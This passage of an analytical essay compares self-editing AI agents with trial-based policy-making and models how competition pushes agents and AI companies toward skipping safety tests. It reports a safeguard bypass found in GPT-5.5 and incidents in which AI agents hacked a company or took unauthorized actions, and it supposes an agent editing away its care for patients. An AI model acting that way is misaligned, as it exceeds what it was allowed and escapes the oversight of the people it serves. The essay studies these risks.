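A government can, in principle, test its plans too. In the 1940s the philosopher Karl Popper recommended doing this through what he called piecemeal social engineering. He thought reformers should make limited changes, compare the results with what they expected, and look for the unwanted consequences that every reform has. Popper thought people already did this constantly, and counted a grocer opening a new shop as a social experiment. He objected to remaking a whole society at once because so many things would change together that nobody could tell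 which measure had caused which result.

Bun's developers rewrote it all at once instead of piecemeal, yet they could trace individual faults to their causes because they could run the old and new programs on the same input. Popper's advice to keep changes small therefore matters most where nobody can try a change on a copy. A government can't copy a society, but it can try a policy in one place and compare that place with others.

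China has done this on a large scale since the 1980s. Ministries typically try a policy in a few places, often in several rounds, and extend it more widely ("from point to surface") if they judge it a success. Heilmann's *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008) argues that a series of such trials helped reformers reorganise state-owned companies after 1978 despite strong opposition. *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise* explains that the method appeals to reformers because it brings local knowledge into national policy and avoids large changes with unknown results. Heilmann's *Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (2009) adds that the government combined these trials with long-term priorities. The central government set the aims and let local officials look for the means, much as the designers of a self-editing agent fix the benchmark and let the agent change its code.

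The same party had run the Great Leap Forward, so the method mattered more than the kind of state. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) reports that earlier trials had usually promoted a model the leadership had already chosen. A trial like that is a demonstration, because no result would make the leadership drop the policy.

The government often drew the wrong conclusions even from the later trials. Wang and Yang collected 633 of them from 1980 to 2020 and found that over 80 percent took place in areas that were better off than the rest. Ministers' political ties and local politicians' hopes of promotion account for nearly half of this bias. Local governments also spent almost 5 percent more on the relevant services during a trial, but didn't do so again when the policy went national. The central government didn't fully allow for these advantages. A policy was more likely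 to become national if its trial area received a windfall from land revenue, although the money had nothing to do with how well the policy worked. Once adopted everywhere, policies helped most in places that resembled the trial sites.

A self-editing system can make the same mistake by keeping a copy that was merely lucky on its test. But it can correct for luck far more easily, by running the copy again on new tasks. Its copies also start out identical, so nobody can bias the result by trying a change on one that was already doing better. It can also run many more trials. The 633 Chinese policies average about 16 a year, while the Darwin Gödel Machine makes 16 edits in a little over a day at the pace it kept in the comparison with ELITE.

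These advantages are large, but an agent gets them only if it runs trials. A government that tests a policy in a few counties and drops it if it fails is more like the Darwin Gödel Machine than like Stalin's planners. An agent that adopts a sweeping redesign based on its own analysis alone is planning in the way Scott warned about, even if it could easily have tried the redesign on copies first.

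### When an agent has to plan

An agent can copy itself but not the customers, courts or power stations it deals with, so sometimes it can't run a useful trial. A copy negotiating with a simulated trade union learns only how the simulated union behaves. The agent could let a new version handle one customer in a hundred and compare the results, which is close to what Chinese ministries do when they test policies in some counties. That doesn't work for a job that happens only once, such as negotiating a peace treaty. The agent then has to predict what the change will do, and it depends on its model of the world as much as any planner does.

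Some changes are hard to test even with many copies. A change to memory that causes trouble only after five years needs a five-year trial, unless the designers can speed up whatever causes the trouble. Changes to goals are even harder to test, because if ten copies have different goals and each judges the results by its own, each may rate itself the best. The trial needs a judge other than the copies, and someone has to choose that judge without the help of a trial.

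An agent can also lose the benefit of trials by keeping too few versions. For example, an agent might keep its notes in one long file and solve 50 percent of its tasks. An edit that moves the notes into a database lowers this to 45 percent, because the agent doesn't yet know how to search one. A second edit that adds a search tool would raise it to 60 percent, but a system that keeps only the best scorer discards the database version before anyone can make that edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such versions and sometimes builds on them. This is sensible because an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. *Hyperagents* uses the same arrangement to stop the search from settling too early on one design, and reports little or no progress in runs without this open-ended exploration.

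An archive isn't always necessary. ELITE improved its agent over ten rounds while keeping a single line of descent. But its conditions didn't change, and variety is most useful when they do. If each of five unrelated designs has a 10 percent chance of failing under a new rule, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If the five are close relatives with the same weakness, the chance is still about 10 percent. American farmers had this problem in 1970, when a fungus destroyed roughly 15 percent of the country's maize. Their hybrid seed came in many brands, but most of it shared one inherited trait that made it vulnerable.

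The number of versions in an archive is a poor measure of its variety. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, every version descends from one agent and relies on the same frozen language model. If that model has a blind spot, a hundred versions may all share it, and in that case choosing the best of them won't remove it.

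## What rivals do to these advantages

Testing copies, waiting for slow effects and going back to an earlier version all take time or reduce an agent's ability. An agent with rivals may have all these safeguards and decide that using them would put it too far behind.

Rivals may also make the safeguards less necessary. Soviet collective farming lasted for about sixty years, partly because the state didn't let better farmers take over the land. An agent that ruins its own memory could lose its customers to another agent within weeks.

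### Competition as a corrector

A market can stop a bad plan without anyone understanding it. Even Scott, who distrusts large markets, concedes that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". A firm that keeps losing money on a redesign has to drop it or close, even if its managers are sure of the plan.

This kind of correction doesn't depend on self-knowledge, because customers can leave an agent without knowing which of its hundred edits made it worse. It also works on an agent that has changed its standards and sees nothing wrong with itself, since customers still judge it by their own standards.

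But competition removes a faulty agent without repairing it, and the people who relied on the agent bear the losses until it is gone. A simplification can also be profitable for a long time before it does visible harm, as pure spruce was. A landowner who kept his mixed forest would have earned less than his neighbours during that time, and might have had to sell to one of them. Competition would then have spread the mistake for a whole rotation before selecting against it, and would have left fewer old forests to learn from.

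### Careful and hasty agents

Suppose each edit raises an agent's ability by 3 percent. A careful agent tests every edit thoroughly and has time for 10 in a year, so it reaches 1.03¹⁰, or 1.34 times its starting ability. A hasty agent skips most of the tests and makes 20 edits, enough to reach 1.81 times. The careful agent's tests catch every disabling fault, but each of the hasty agent's edits has a 2 percent chance of permanently disabling it. Its chance of surviving all 20 is 0.98²⁰, about 67 percent, so its ability averages only about 1.21 times its starting level. The two agents would average the same ability if the chance of a fault were about 1.5 percent per edit.

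However, customers choose only among the agents that survive. If 100 agents of each kind start the year, about 67 hasty ones finish it at 1.81 and all 100 careful ones finish at 1.34. A customer who wants the best agent will choose a hasty one, and so will a developer looking for a design to copy. The 33 that failed are no longer there to deter them, so haste can spread even though it lowers the average.

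How far it spreads depends on how customers divide their work. If they divide it in proportion to ability, the careful agents get slightly more work, because their combined ability is 134, compared with 121. If every customer hires the leader, the careful agents get none.

In a contest between one careful and one hasty agent, the hasty one will probably lead unless the chance of a fault is above 3.4 percent per edit. Between 1.5 and 3.4 percent, haste is worse on average but more likely to win. This range widens when there are more hasty agents. At a fault rate of 10 percent per edit, each hasty agent has a 12 percent chance of surviving the year, but with ten of them, the chance that at least one survives to take the lead is 73 percent.

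Each agent also has to consider what its rival will do. The figures below show an agent's chance of finishing in the lead, assuming a 2 percent chance of a fault and a coin toss to settle ties.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is careful | 50% | 33% |
| Agent is hasty | 67% | 44% |

The agent does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. But if both hurry, each has a smaller chance of leading than if both were careful, and there is an 11 percent chance that neither survives.

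A saved copy makes haste less dangerous, because an agent can recover from a fault that someone notices. But rivals also discourage an agent from restoring it. If a hasty agent discovers after its twentieth edit that the tenth was faulty, restoring the version from before the tenth takes it from 1.81 back to 1.30, behind even the careful agents, so it has a strong reason to patch the fault and carry on.

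### When one fault harms everyone

In these examples, a fault harms only the agent that has it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a fault in the winner is a disaster for everyone.

"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

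Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that all choose the same safety level. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams have no further reason to change when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

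s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with µ, because a team gains less by cutting corners when differences in capability are large. With five teams, full enmity and µ at 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Halving the enmity reduces it to 20 percent.

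Knowing more about capability usually makes the race more dangerous. When every team knows how capable the others are, the strongest always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how safe it can be and still win. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, its safety level is 0.1. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for full enmity and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
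|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams sometimes makes the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When µ is 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Sharing information can also help when enmity and µ are both low.

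Agents that compete on public benchmarks would know roughly how close their race was, and in this model having that knowledge is usually the most dangerous situation. That result concerns information about capability. Information about precautions could make the race safer, because rivals can keep an agreement to be careful only if they can check on one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, along with merging teams and building trust.

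The model allows only one race and one choice of safety, so its percentages are not forecasts. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that above a critical market size, firms race to build highly capable AI even though they expect that achieving it will leave them worse off. A firm that held back would presumably still face the danger from the others.

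### How people and language models play

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100. But a winner who had always chosen Unsafe then had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The risk was proportionally lower for a winner who had chosen Unsafe less often.

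In the 60 percent version, two players who always choose Safe earn about 59 each on average, and two who always choose Unsafe earn about 27. A player who chooses Safe against a rival who chooses Unsafe earns only about 5. The researchers simulated a population in which players tended to copy more successful strategies. At 60 percent, the most common strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, so two players using it always choose Unsafe. A strategy that starts with Safe prevailed only at 90 percent.

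The real players chose Unsafe about as often at 90 percent as at 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, but the rival's last move did. For players who were level and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival was associated with nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. The researchers had not planned these last two analyses. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much risk competition itself added.

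Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 percent of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite chose it 83 percent of the time. People chose it 56 percent of the time. Competition therefore doesn't make every agent equally reckless. But the winners had chosen Unsafe about 20 percentage points more often than the losers, so a developer who copied winners would tend to copy their riskier play.

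The models' choices may not reflect much understanding of the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model in detail, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

### Losses that competition rewards

Competition corrects faults that get an agent replaced, but an agent can lose something important without being replaced. Suppose an agent orders and recommends medicines for a pharmacy. If an edit makes it lose count of the stock, the pharmacy runs out of medicines and hires another agent. But if the edit instead makes it stop caring whether patients need what it recommends, sales rise and the pharmacy keeps it. The agent won't reverse that edit itself, because it no longer cares what patients need.

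Competition can gradually remove a value that puts an agent at even a small disadvantage. Suppose one agent's ability grows 3 percent per edit, while another's grows 2.8 percent because it refuses any edit that would make it mislead patients. After 100 edits, the second agent is about 18 percent behind, and customers who look only at ability will choose the first.

Scott remarks that simplification must pay, but this is a weak safeguard because a redesign can be profitable while destroying things that nobody pays for, such as the peasants' grazing in the German forests. He also points out that a market reduces quality to quantity through prices, so profit is another narrow measure of success that, like a benchmark, can leave out things that matter.

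Competition could protect a value if the people choosing between agents could see it and cared about it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a version of this the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in this account, though he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Recruits can reward only practices they know about, so before competition could protect a value inside an agent, outsiders would need a test for it that they trust.

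### Testing time at AI companies

Recent evidence from AI companies shows that competition, or at least the pace of releases, is reducing the time for safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut this time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, using automated tools and testing nearly final models. Automation may explain part of the cut, so the shorter tests are not necessarily weaker.

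A year later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which has strong hacking abilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute couldn't properly check the final version. Rivals were moving fast too. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* reports that in September 2026 ten Chinese companies launched 16 models and the main American developers launched or updated at least ten. This doesn't prove that rivals caused the gap in testing.

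Companies have also slowed down after visible failures, without a rival having to replace them. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

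Waiting is harder to justify to shareholders before anything has gone wrong. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies coordinate to gain time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks without such an agreement, mostly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

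These are decisions by organisations, and agents might decide differently. Companies have to consider courts, investors and employees who can resign. An agent can run tests on thousands of copies at once, so where a company needs weeks for a test, the agent may mainly need computing power. Agents that could inspect each other's code might also be able to verify each other's promises to test, whereas companies need outside evaluators to do this. But a fast agent could fall further behind than a company would while waiting for slow effects to appear. If a rival makes one edit a day and gains 3 percent each time, it will be 51 percent ahead after a 14-day wait.
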